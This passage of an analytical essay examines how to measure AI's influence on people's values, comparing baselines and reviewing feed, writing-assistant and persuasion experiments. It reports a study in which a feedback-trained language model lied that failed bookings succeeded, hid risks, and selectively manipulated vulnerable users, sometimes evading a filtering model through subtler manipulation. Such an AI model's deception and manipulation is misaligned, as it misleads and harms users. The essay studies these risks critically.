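Leaving people alone isn't always right either. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. When tired, she rates a nudge −100 and inaction 10. Once energized, she rates a nudge 100 and inaction −100. Bob's ratings are the same, and the AI's actions change his state in the same way, so an objective that uses only this information must treat the two alike. It either leaves both alone, which keeps Diana on the couch, or influences both, which turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.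 Someone who wants to help Diana and protect Bob has to judge which changes are good.

### Language models that learned to please users

Bob is imaginary, but language models can also learn to influence people to get better feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on the conversations with the best and worst ratings, then collected new ones.

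Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful behaviour. When a booking tool failed, it told users their booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. When users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks, and many more users went ahead. The simulated users who went ahead had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the rest of the conversation higher.

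The researchers then simulated therapy conversations in which only some users were easy to sway. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, and encouraged their harmful wishes while behaving normally with everyone else. More safety training during the process did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

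The experiment shows that training on feedback can produce these strategies, but not how common they are in real products. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the users who were undecided about harmful actions weren't realistic. Most of the behaviour involved flattering or deceiving users without changing what they valued.

This limits how much a baseline could have helped. The easily swayed users in the therapy conversations already wanted encouragement, so judging the model by their initial preferences would have rewarded much the same replies. The users with failed bookings gave good ratings because they didn't know the bookings had failed, so they needed accurate information rather than different preferences. A baseline seems most useful for the undecided users, because designers could ask how those users would have judged the advice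 if the model hadn't already steered them towards the harmful action.

### What the objectives would mean for a society

Carroll and colleagues suggest that their model could also describe a collective, with each $R_\theta$ representing a society's combined preferences at a given time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a whole population instead of one user. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) reports a common intuition in research on changing norms that AI should respond to gradual changes instead of relying on a fixed snapshot. Responding this way would prevent lock-in, but an AI that follows every change also follows the changes that AI has caused.

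We can use the invented opinion example to infer some of what Carroll and colleagues' objectives would require for a society, which they don't work out themselves. Suppose the opinion is that public canteens shouldn't serve meat, and that an AI plans the menus according to what the majority wants. As before, support starts at 40% and rises by 1.8 points a year with AI, or 1 point without it. Suppose also that without AI, human planners would follow the majority.

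| Standard for the AI | When canteens stop serving meat | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Current values | Year 6, when support reaches 50.8% | The AI can gain by changing opinion |
| Initial values | Never | Lock-in |
| Values on the no-AI path | Year 11, when support would have reached 51% | The AI overrules the actual majority for years |
| Current values, with no influence allowed | Year 11 | The AI may not change opinion at all |
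| Approval by every reachable society | Year 11 | One possible society can block any change |

If the standard is people's current values, the AI can satisfy more people when more of them agree. If 58% of people want canteens without meat, a meatless menu satisfies 58%. If the AI could get everyone to agree, the menu would satisfy 100%. The AI therefore has a reason to reduce disagreement, whichever side it favours. Carroll and colleagues note a similar flaw in an earlier model of collective choice, where the best policy under the model may begin with actions that everybody dislikes if these lead people to agree later.

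If the AI followed people's initial values, it would still be serving meat in year 15, when 67% of people oppose it. If a majority could vote to replace the AI with a planner who followed their current views, the AI would have a reason to keep opposition to meat below 50%, much as it would turn Bob back into a conspiracy theorist.

If the no-AI path is the standard, canteens keep serving meat from year 6 to year 10, although most people no longer want it. Whether officials could justify this depends on how much authority the no-AI path deserves. Derek's problem could also arise for a whole country. Suppose its people would always have wanted to replace cars with public transport but would never have done it without AI. An AI that judged the new system by that wish would keep it running even if people had come to hate it.

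A ban on any influence over values would rule out the AI in this example, which adds 0.8 points a year. Avoiding arguments about meat wouldn't be enough to comply, since the menus may also change what people like to eat and what they consider normal.

The unanimity rule also has the AI drop meat in year 11. Dropping it earlier would displease a society with a majority for meat, and dropping it later would displease one with a majority against, so the AI has to copy what planners would have done without it. It could still make improvements that every reachable society would welcome, such as wasting less food. But because the rule uses each society's combined preferences, it could allow serious harm to a minority if the majority approves. Giving every person in every reachable society a veto would prevent this, but then almost no policy except doing nothing would pass.

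## Which baseline does an experiment on real people test?

Experiments on whether a system changes people's opinions also need a comparison, and the common study designs correspond to the three baselines. A survey of the same people before and after they use the system takes the starting state as its baseline. A control group that never gets the system provides the inaction baseline. A third design switches the system off for some current users and compares them with users who keep it. This resembles stepwise inaction, because the system had already affected both groups before the switch.

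The designs can give different results even when every survey is accurate. Suppose a news app launches in January, when 40% of its future users support some view. Its feed changes users' opinions during the spring and then has no further effect. In December, 47% of users support the view.

| Design | Comparison group | Support in that group | Apparent effect of the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | The same users in January | 40% | 7 points |
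| Control group | Similar people who never had the app, in December | 43% | 4 points |
| Switch-off | Users who lost the feed in November, in December | 47% | 0 points |

Three of the 7 points would have come without the app. The switch-off design shows no effect because one month without the feed doesn't undo what happened in spring.

Many researchers combine an earlier survey with a control group:

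$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{users}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{control}}$$

In the example, this is 7 − 3 = 4 points. The baseline is still inaction, and the January survey only corrects for differences between the groups at the start. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) uses this method with 400 people. Those who had the dialogue gained in humility compared with the control group, and the advantage was just as large 14 days later.

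A before-and-after figure alone is harder to interpret. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), people's ratings of a belief moved by about 16 points on average during a conversation with a language model, counting moves in either direction. Some people answer differently when asked twice, even if nothing has happened in between, so this figure probably includes some change the model didn't cause.

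### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested one system in two of these ways at once. In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow.

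The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, without X's cooperation. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last one, and about 85% of those said they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed.

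This produced four groups. The table gives their average answers at the end, without any statistical adjustment.

| | Chronological throughout | Chronological, then algorithm | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm, then chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Find the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
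| Negative about President Zelensky of Ukraine | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved people's answers in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. Turning it off changed the index by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small sample can't explain the lack of a clear effect, since the switch-off comparison included 3,759 people and the switch-on comparison 1,206. The reported significance level implies a margin of error of about 0.04 for the switch-off result, so the experiment would have detected a shift back of 0.12.

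The comparison with inaction therefore suggests that the algorithm influenced opinion, while the comparison with switching it off suggests that it didn't. Both can be right, because people who switch the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to and go on reading their posts. During the experiment, people who got the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists. The researchers found that a chronological feed would show these people 60% more posts by conservative accounts than it showed people who had stayed chronological all along. Similarly, the stepwise baseline doesn't count the damage to a vase that is already falling from a tower.

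A regulator who switched the feed off for a sample of users would find that seven weeks without it changes little. That result would not show that the feed had never changed anyone's views, or that a ban would restore the views people held before.

However, Gauthier and colleagues infer that the algorithm's effects last by comparing two groups of users who had chosen different feeds before the study, rather than by turning the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The chronological users were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained after the researchers weighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But people who opt out of a default may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as their desire for control, and the researchers acknowledge that this could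 explain part of the result. A direct test would give chronological users the algorithm for seven weeks, take it away and survey them again some weeks later.

The table is weak evidence of a lasting effect. After seven weeks, the people newly on the algorithm gave answers close to those of its long-standing users, as we'd expect if most of the influence comes early. If so, we can't estimate the effect of a full year by multiplying 0.12 by seven or eight.

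The comparison with inaction is also imperfect, because the algorithmic feed was the default and many chronological users had probably seen it before they opted out. For them, the baseline is a world in which the algorithm stayed off from July 2023, so the estimate doesn't include any earlier influence.

The researchers asked about these opinions only at the end, so a before-and-after comparison isn't possible. It would have been misleading anyway, because the investigations into Trump were in the news that summer and could have changed people's minds whichever feed they used.

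Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost (2026) that the effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks. The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

### Switching off more than the algorithm

Earlier studies had mostly switched algorithms off. In one from the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Another, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, substantially reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics, and their attitudes didn't measurably change either. These results could mean that Meta's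 algorithms have little political influence, or that they had already influenced users and the effect lasted. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off can't distinguish these explanations.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* avoids this problem but makes yet another comparison. The researchers randomly assigned people to a first video and to one of several recommendation systems modelled on YouTube's. After people chose and watched five videos, their attitudes differed very little between systems. Everybody had some recommender, so the experiment can't show how YouTube's recommender compares with having none. The researchers also say their design doesn't address long-term exposure.

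Switching off a whole platform for individual users has had political effects. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook in 2018. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the deactivation reduced political polarization. In a later experiment, during the 2020 election, deactivation reduced reported net votes for Trump, but this result did not meet the researchers' preset significance threshold.

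Deactivation also starts with current users, so it is close to the stepwise baseline. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that it gives a different result because it removes more. A person who turns off the algorithm still sees posts from the accounts it introduced, but a person who leaves Facebook does not. The measured effect therefore depends on whether the experimenters remove the ranking or the whole platform.

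Neither experiment shows what its participants would have thought if they had never joined Facebook. Years of use may have changed their friendships and news-reading habits, and a short break leaves most of those changes in place. Comparing participants' views before and during the break would have had a different problem, especially in 2020, when the difference would have included the effect of the election campaign.

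### Twitter's one per cent

Twitter created a control group that comes much closer to the inaction baseline. When the company introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it excluded a random 1% of users worldwide, who continued to see only posts and reposts from accounts they followed, newest first. By 2020, this group contained nearly 2 million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a sample of 4% of the other users.

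They measured how many people in each group encountered a tweet from a given set, such as all tweets by one party's legislators. With each count taken as a share of its group,

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{reach with ranking}}{\text{reach without ranking}} - 1$$

An amplification of 0% means ranking makes no difference, and 100% means it doubles the reach. The researchers collected tweets from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six of the countries, the algorithm amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. The gap was widest in Canada (167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals), followed by the United Kingdom (176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour). The difference in Germany wasn't statistically significant.

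The result depends on how the tweets are grouped. When Huszár and colleagues measured each politician separately, amplification was not significantly associated with party. Party and individual results can differ because politicians' audiences overlap. A party whose members all reach the same people has a smaller combined reach than one whose members reach different people, even if the algorithm boosts each politician equally.

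The control group had never had the ranked feed, so its members couldn't have started following accounts that the ranking had shown them. If Twitter had instead switched the ranking off for some users in 2020, their chronological feeds would have included posts from accounts they had discovered through four years of ranking. Judging by what happened on X, the measured amplification would probably have been smaller. Comparing 2020 feeds with 2016 feeds would also have reflected four years of changes in politics and in who used Twitter.

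The study measured what people saw and didn't measure whether their beliefs changed. The algorithm also influenced the control group, because its members saw tweets and reposts by people who used the ranked feed. If ranking makes a post popular, more people repost it, and some of those reposts reach the control group. Huszár and colleagues therefore say their data can't provide an unbiased estimate of the average effect. They expect this contact to make the groups more alike, which would probably make their figures too low.

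Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, so the comparison that researchers later used to judge the algorithm had helped to shape it. Something similar could happen with a control group for AI's influence on values if developers used it to adjust their systems.

### An assistant that finishes the sentence

A language model can suggest the words people use to state an opinion, whereas feeds choose among posts that people have written. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them wrote with an assistant configured to argue one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

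*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and others, appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It describes two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about social issues while an assistant offered biased completions. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the topics. In a survey after the task, people's attitudes had moved towards the position the assistant favoured.

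Particle.news' news summary *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. It also reports that they shifted even when people didn't accept the suggested text, and that warnings about bias made no meaningful difference. If that is right, counting accepted suggestions would underestimate the influence.

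Comparing people who had the assistant with people who wrote without it uses an inaction baseline that starts at the writing task. The choice of baseline matters because writing about an issue can change someone's mind. People who have to defend a position for ten minutes may think of an argument they hadn't considered. In a before-and-after survey of the assistant's users, any resulting change would look like the assistant's effect. People who write unaided do the same writing task, so comparing the two groups removes the effect of writing.

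A switch-off study would take the assistant away from people who had used it for a year and compare them with people who kept it. It might find no difference if the first group's views had already changed, or if they kept borrowing phrases from their older posts. The existing experiments can't settle this because they measure opinion after a single task. They also tested assistants that the researchers had deliberately biased, so they show that such assistants can influence people, but not how much the assistants now in email programs and word processors have done so.

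The influence can also reach people who never use an assistant. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers stated their opinion in a paragraph, then edited an AI version until they were satisfied. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better than their own text. If they post that version, any distortion in it changes what readers think other people believe, and those readers might be in the control group of another experiment.

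### Ten months after a conversation

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tracked opinions for an unusually long time and provide a choice of baselines. In their first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it in writing with a persuader and rated it again, without being told whether the persuader was an AI model or a human. A typical policy conversation lasted 14 minutes. Another group talked to a chatbot about something non-political.

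The non-political chat is an inaction baseline in which the AI is present but doesn't try to persuade anyone. The human persuaders provide a different comparison, in which a person makes the same case instead of the AI. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again. The figures below come from these participants' conversations.

| Comparison | Effect of AI straight afterwards | Effect of AI five to ten months later |
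|---|---|---|
| A chat about something else | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| A human persuader | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |

The AI's measured effect also depends on which humans it is compared with. Straight after the conversation, its lead was 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public, 5.9 over professional fundraisers and 4.6 over elite debaters. The lead over the debaters disappeared after they had practised against the AI and the researchers had limited it to messages of human length at human speed. So an AI that replaces a poor campaigner changes opinion more than one that replaces a good campaigner, even if it sends the same messages. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly say that whether AI persuasion will leave people better informed depends on what it displaces.

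The researchers used the ratings from before the conversation to adjust the estimates. If they had used those ratings as the baseline instead, the long-term result would have included the effects of ten months of British politics. The comparison with people who had chatted about something else removes most of those effects, because both groups lived through the same months.

The AI made no further attempt to persuade these people after the experiment ended, so the follow-up measured how much of the effect remained without its cause. Only about 15% did, whereas the gap in the earlier example grew by itself. An inaction rollout based on the immediate result would therefore have overestimated the lasting effect almost sevenfold. On X, the algorithm had left people with new accounts to follow, which could keep renewing its influence. A single conversation leaves nothing comparable, which may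 explain part of the difference.

The effect also doesn't fade at a steady rate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study with GPT-4o, found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, about 0.01% of it would be left after ten months, but the later study found far more. Part of the effect seems to fade within weeks, while a smaller part lasts much longer. However, the two studies used different models and participants, so they may not describe the same curve.

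The remaining 1.9 points are also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3, and the researchers hadn't registered the follow-up in advance. In a fourth experiment, AI raised donations to a charity by 21 pence out of a possible £1, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. The researchers detected neither effect in a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

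Most chatbot users have many conversations. If each weekly conversation on a topic shifted opinions by a lasting 1.9 points, a year of them would add up to 99 points on a 100-point scale. That is absurd, so the effects must level off somewhere, but this experiment can't show where. *Talk2AI* (2026) offers some data on repetition, from people who discussed the same topic with a chatbot once a week for four weeks. It randomly assigned them to one of four models, so it can compare one chatbot with another. To see how opinions develop over the month, analysts would have to compare people's later opinions with those from their first week, which means using the starting-state baseline again.

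### A control group in the same society

None of these experiments measures the no-AI path of a society, because the people in the control groups live among people who use AI. Let $Y(1,s)$ be the average support for a view among AI users when a share $s$ of the population uses AI, and let $Y(0,s)$ be the support among non-users in that same society. Support without any AI is $Y(0,0)$. The full effect on users is then

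$$Y(1,s) - Y(0,0) = \big[\,Y(1,s) - Y(0,s)\,\big] + \big[\,Y(0,s) - Y(0,0)\,\big]$$

An ordinary experiment estimates only the first bracket, which was 4 of the 9 points in the earlier example of users and abstainers.

Contact between the groups usually makes them more alike, as Huszár and colleagues assume, but it doesn't have to. Suppose support would be 50% without AI. AI moves its users to 52%, and non-users, irritated by the users' enthusiasm, move to 48%. The difference measured in an experiment would be 4 points, twice the real effect on users, so we can't treat an experiment's result as a safe minimum for the real effect.

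AI can also change the posts available for everyone to read. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that Meta's feed experiment couldn't capture how ranking algorithms affect what users write. If angry posts spread further, people learn to write them, and those posts appear in chronological feeds too. Switching the feeds of a few thousand people hardly changes what everyone else writes.

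Studying a platform as a whole can therefore reveal an effect even when an experiment on individual users finds none. The X experiment found no significant effect on how much people disliked the other party. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) instead analyses the structure of the debate and reports that a chronological feed consistently makes it less segregated. Both results can be true, since a debate can become less divided into separate camps without anyone in it feeling warmer towards the other side.

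The date of an experiment also affects which baseline it tests. Hackenburg and colleagues ran theirs between October 2025 and May 2026, about three years after the release of ChatGPT. Their control group chatted about something else, which stands in for a world where the AI never argued for the policy. But AI had already had years to influence British newspapers, schools and conversations, and those effects are present in both groups. The control group therefore gives an inaction baseline for one conversation and something closer to a stepwise baseline for the society. AI's total effect on that society could be large even if every new experiment found a small effect.

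The study periods are also short for questions about values. The X experiment lasted seven weeks, and the longest follow-up of an AI conversation here was after about ten months. Twitter's control group lasted for years, but the study of it measured exposure rather than values. Views on marriage or punishment can take decades to change, and nobody could keep a random sample of children away from AI until they were adults.

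Experimenters could get closer by assigning whole towns instead of individuals. If some towns received an AI tutor in all their schools two years before others, the difference between towns would include the effects of conversations among neighbours and changes in how teachers teach. It would still exclude AI's influence through things the towns share, such as national newspapers, laws and films, because that influence would also reach the towns still waiting for the tutor.

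## Can a rule for restraining one agent be used to judge a society?

Designers invented these baselines to restrain one agent during one task, whereas researchers studying a society use them to describe how AI has changed its values. These researchers also have no simulator, and AI may already have influenced their idea of a good outcome.

### A bad incentive or a wrong number

Agents interfere and offset because doing so lowers their penalty. A measure that nobody uses to train or select systems gives them no such incentive. For example, a sociologist who compares this year's survey with one from 2021 gives no chatbot a reason to keep public opinion from changing. She may blame AI for changes that had other causes, but that would only make her report wrong.

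She can also correct it by publishing a revised figure, and her surveys remain valid. But if a developer had trained its system to keep the survey results unchanged for ten years, no new analysis could give people back the time in which they might have changed their minds.

National surveys are too slow to train a model on directly, though a developer could use simulated users instead. A developer can also turn a measure into a target just by choosing among versions of a model based on their scores. Suppose a regulator allows a shift of 5 points, and a developer tests 20 versions that would each shift opinion by 8 points. If the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance that at least one version scores below 5 is about 75%. The developer could then release that version in good faith, even though it would shift opinion by 8 points.

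Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, predicts something similar for social statistics. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts whatever it was supposed to monitor. The Guerrilla Foundation, a grant-maker, quotes the law in a blog post criticising results-based funding. The law is a rule of thumb and sets no threshold for how much use is too much. A university survey that no official acts on is probably safe. The pressure begins when a score determines whether a company may release a model, and it increases with the money at stake.

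### What happens by default and what should happen

In a comment on Krakovna's post about the red light, Adam Shimi asked whether a baseline should include a value judgment. In some of her examples, the baseline is what ought to happen, while in others, such as the car hitting the pedestrian, it is what ought not to happen. Krakovna replied that a baseline only describes what happens by default, and that its purpose is to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. Specifying what should happen would usually require human input for each environment, which researchers working on impact measures generally try to avoid.

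Shimi still felt that killing someone by doing nothing was different from not killing someone by doing nothing. Vika compared doing nothing to never deploying the agent, so if someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. She suspected that some of his intuition came from the word "killing", which implies responsibility, and suggested imagining that someone dies while you are doing nothing.

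Vika's answer works well for a penalty, since designers specify separately what they want the agent to achieve. But it means that the no-AI path can only help us work out how much of a change in values AI caused, not whether the change is bad.

AI may speed up a change that people endorse. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short dialogues with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Suppose a conspiracy theory blames a minority for a disease, belief in it is already falling by 1 point a year, and chatbots double the pace. After ten years, belief would be 10 points lower than it would have been without AI. Many former believers and the minority would be glad of this.

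The no-AI path can also be bad, because powerful people manipulated values for their own ends long before AI and would still do so without it. Suppose a government is preparing for war, and its broadcasters keep telling people that the enemy deserves no mercy. Without AI, support for killing prisoners would rise from 10% to 40%, but chatbots that answer questions about the enemy accurately keep it at 15%. A penalty on distance from the no-AI path would count this 25-point difference against the chatbots, and it would be smaller if they repeated the broadcasters' message.

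Even the same departure can be good or bad depending on something the baseline doesn't include. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* models people with personal assistants that learn their values. Let $V$ be a user's values, $M$ the assistant's picture of them, and $E$ the values that best fit current conditions. If we leave out random changes and differences between people, the model becomes

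$$M_{t+1} - M_t = \lambda\,(V_t - M_t), \qquad V_{t+1} - V_t = \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + w\,(E_t - V_t)$$

where $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture, $\alpha$ is how strongly it pulls the user towards that picture, and $w$ is how quickly people learn from their surroundings. Suppose conditions change steadily, so that $E$ moves by $v$ each year. Eventually $V$ and $M$ move at the same pace. The first equation then gives $V - M = v/\lambda$, and putting this into the second gives

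$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

With invented values of 1 point a year for $v$, 0.2 for $w$, 0.1 for $\lambda$ and 0.05 for $\alpha$, people are 5 points behind current conditions without AI and 7.5 points behind with it. The assistants treat users according to the values those users held ten years ago. This slows change much as interference would, although the assistants aren't trying to hold anyone back and nobody has optimised anything against a baseline.

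In the model, the extra 2.5 points are a loss because $E$ is defined as the set of values that bring people the most benefit. But if $E$ were the set of values that a wartime government rewards, the same 2.5 points would be a small protection against propaganda. The researchers say they make no ethical claims with $E$ and that resisting some social pressures may be morally necessary. In a real society, people disagree about what $E$ is.

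Carroll and colleagues found the same problem with individuals, since changing the story behind their numbers could change whether an influence seemed desirable. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) describes an older example from efforts to remove bias from language software. Researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". A program can measure both associations, but someone has to decide which is a harmful stereotype.

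### How people come to change their minds

We could ask how people came to change their values instead of measuring how far those values have moved. Nora Ammann takes this approach in *The Value Change Problem*, a series of online posts. She wants AI systems neither to cause illegitimate changes in values nor to prevent legitimate ones. For her, whether a change is legitimate depends on the process that produced it, and political philosophers use the word in the same procedural sense when they apply it to institutions.

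Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches one jazz video after another because a recommender keeps offering them. Measured by distance, all three changes are the same size. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, because Daniel directed the process himself and could have slowed, redirected or stopped it. Finley's case is mixed because nobody coerced Finley, but the recommender served its company's interests and may have encouraged compulsive viewing.

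A shift in collective values can include all of these. In the opinion example, AI has persuaded 8 people out of a hundred. Suppose that 5 of them asked a chatbot for arguments on both sides and thought them over, 2 drifted toward the views in their feeds, and 1 believed a false claim. The distance is 8 points, but under Ammann's account only the last person's change is clearly objectionable, and the changes in the 2 who drifted are doubtful. The system that held opinion at 40% is also objectionable under this account, even though no one's views changed, because it prevented people from changing their minds legitimately.

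The account has trouble with people who want to bind themselves. Someone might join a treatment programme that she can't leave for a month, because she knows she would otherwise give up after a week. Although she can't change course during that month, she might approve of the programme both before and after it. Ammann acknowledges that her criterion may rule out some good changes. It would rule out pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless people could back out. She accepts this because she fears that giving up on legitimacy would lead to much worse.

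*Who's in Charge?* turns a similar idea into rules for classifying real conversations. Besides thoughtful moral learning, it exempts conversations in which AI helps users put into words values they already held, or users explore a viewpoint without adopting it. It also exempts changes in values that follow naturally from correcting a factual mistake. Researchers can apply such rules to transcripts without estimating how a whole society would have developed.

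However, the rules count a distortion only if it can be attributed to the AI's influence within that conversation. This has the same weakness as the stepwise baseline. If a user's views shift slightly in each of 200 conversations, the shift in each one might look too small to count as a distortion. The rules also miss anyone who picks up a chatbot's opinion from a friend. And we can't attribute a change to AI without some idea of what would have happened otherwise, so judging the process still requires a baseline.

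Two papers extend this concern from individual minds to institutions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes performance from authorization. For example, a platform may rank posts very well without the right to decide what millions of people read. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) claims that even a correct decision by an AI lacks legitimacy if people had no due process. On this view, an AI that moved a country 8 points towards a better opinion might still have wronged that country's people.

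Gabriel and Keeling (2025) propose aligning AI with principles that a fair process produces instead of with a fixed set of values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* objects that, under such proposals, people have to keep making moral choices when objectives conflict. This doesn't seem to defeat the proposals, since courts and parliaments also have to keep making such choices.

A more serious limitation is that judging each change separately can miss the overall effect. Suppose one company's chatbot led nearly everyone in a country to the same moral view through honest, thoughtful conversations. Every individual change might pass Ammann's test, but the country would have lost most of its disagreement on the question, and almost everyone would share any error in the chatbot's reasoning. So the size of the overall shift still matters, even when each change seems fair.

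### One run and no restart

Krakovna and colleagues ran 1.6 million training episodes for each penalty in each of their grid worlds. The agents could break vases freely while they learned, because every episode began with the vases intact. The researchers also had their perfect simulator and the hidden performance function.

A regulator that sets a penalty too low can't return everyone in a society to their earlier views and try a higher one. If it sets the penalty too high, it may never find out which changes it prevented. There is also no hidden function that scores whether a society's values have developed well.

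Collecting more data won't remove the uncertainty about the no-AI path. Suppose analysts estimate that support would have been 50% without AI, give or take 6 points, because they disagree about how opinion would have developed. If actual support is 58%, AI has raised it by somewhere between 2 and 14 points. Surveying a million people instead of a thousand would make the 58% more precise, but the range would still be 12 points wide. A regulator with a limit of 5 points couldn't tell whether AI had exceeded it.

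Over long periods, we can't even be sure who would live on the no-AI path. Chatbots change how people spend their time, which changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born. In thirty years, many young adults will have no counterpart in the world without AI, so we can't ask what they would have thought there. Researchers call such consequences butterfly effects, and some object that, because of them, no real-world action has a low impact. This is less of a problem for judging collective values than for penalizing every physical change, because analysts can still compare average opinion in two populations made up of different people.

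### When the judges have changed too

The people who judge the result may also have changed. Alex Turner, in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, lists events that make little difference to the physical world but would matter a great deal to the person involved. One is taking a pill that makes you think murder is fine. Someone who has taken it may see nothing wrong with the result, so asking her afterwards wouldn't reveal the harm. In the comments, Turner describes an AI that tries to prevent any drop in a person's own estimate of what she can achieve. If she is about to realise she is driving towards a cliff, the AI does best by distracting her.

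People's trust in an AI can be misleading in a similar way. In the model from *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, the probability that someone uses an assistant is

$$P(\text{use}) = e^{-\gamma d^2}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the user's values and the assistant's picture of them, and $\gamma$ sets how much a mismatch puts people off. The formula doesn't include how well either of them fits current conditions. A user and an assistant who agree with each other can therefore both become badly outdated while the user keeps relying on the assistant. The researchers call this a trust trap.

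*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the same difficulty affects government, because culture shapes the values people govern by. If AI changes the culture, it also changes the people who would have to regulate AI. The paper states as fact that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The feed experiments in the previous section don't support such a confident claim, but the argument about regulators doesn't depend on it.

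There is some evidence that chatbots can change the standards people judge by. The experiment in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* had one condition aimed at making moral judgments stricter, one aimed at making them more lenient, and a control condition. The researchers conclude that chatbots can influence moral values in a chosen direction. If members of an ethics panel had similar conversations, the panel's standards could become stricter or more lenient before it discussed AI.

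*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* suggests that regular contact with AI may make people more willing to accept AI agency. Suppose that in year 0, 30% of people think it is acceptable for AI to influence people's moral views, and in year 10, 60% do. A rule that permits whatever the majority accepts would forbid an 8-point shift in moral views if judged by year 0 opinion, but allow it if judged by year 10 opinion. The poll results can't show whether people became more accepting because AI treated them well, because AI persuaded them, or both.

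One response is to keep the original standard. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this in a mathematical model of a person who takes advice from an AI. It defines disempowerment at time $t$ as

$$\text{Dis}_t = V^{\text{alone}}_{u_0}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^{\text{beh}}_t\big]$$

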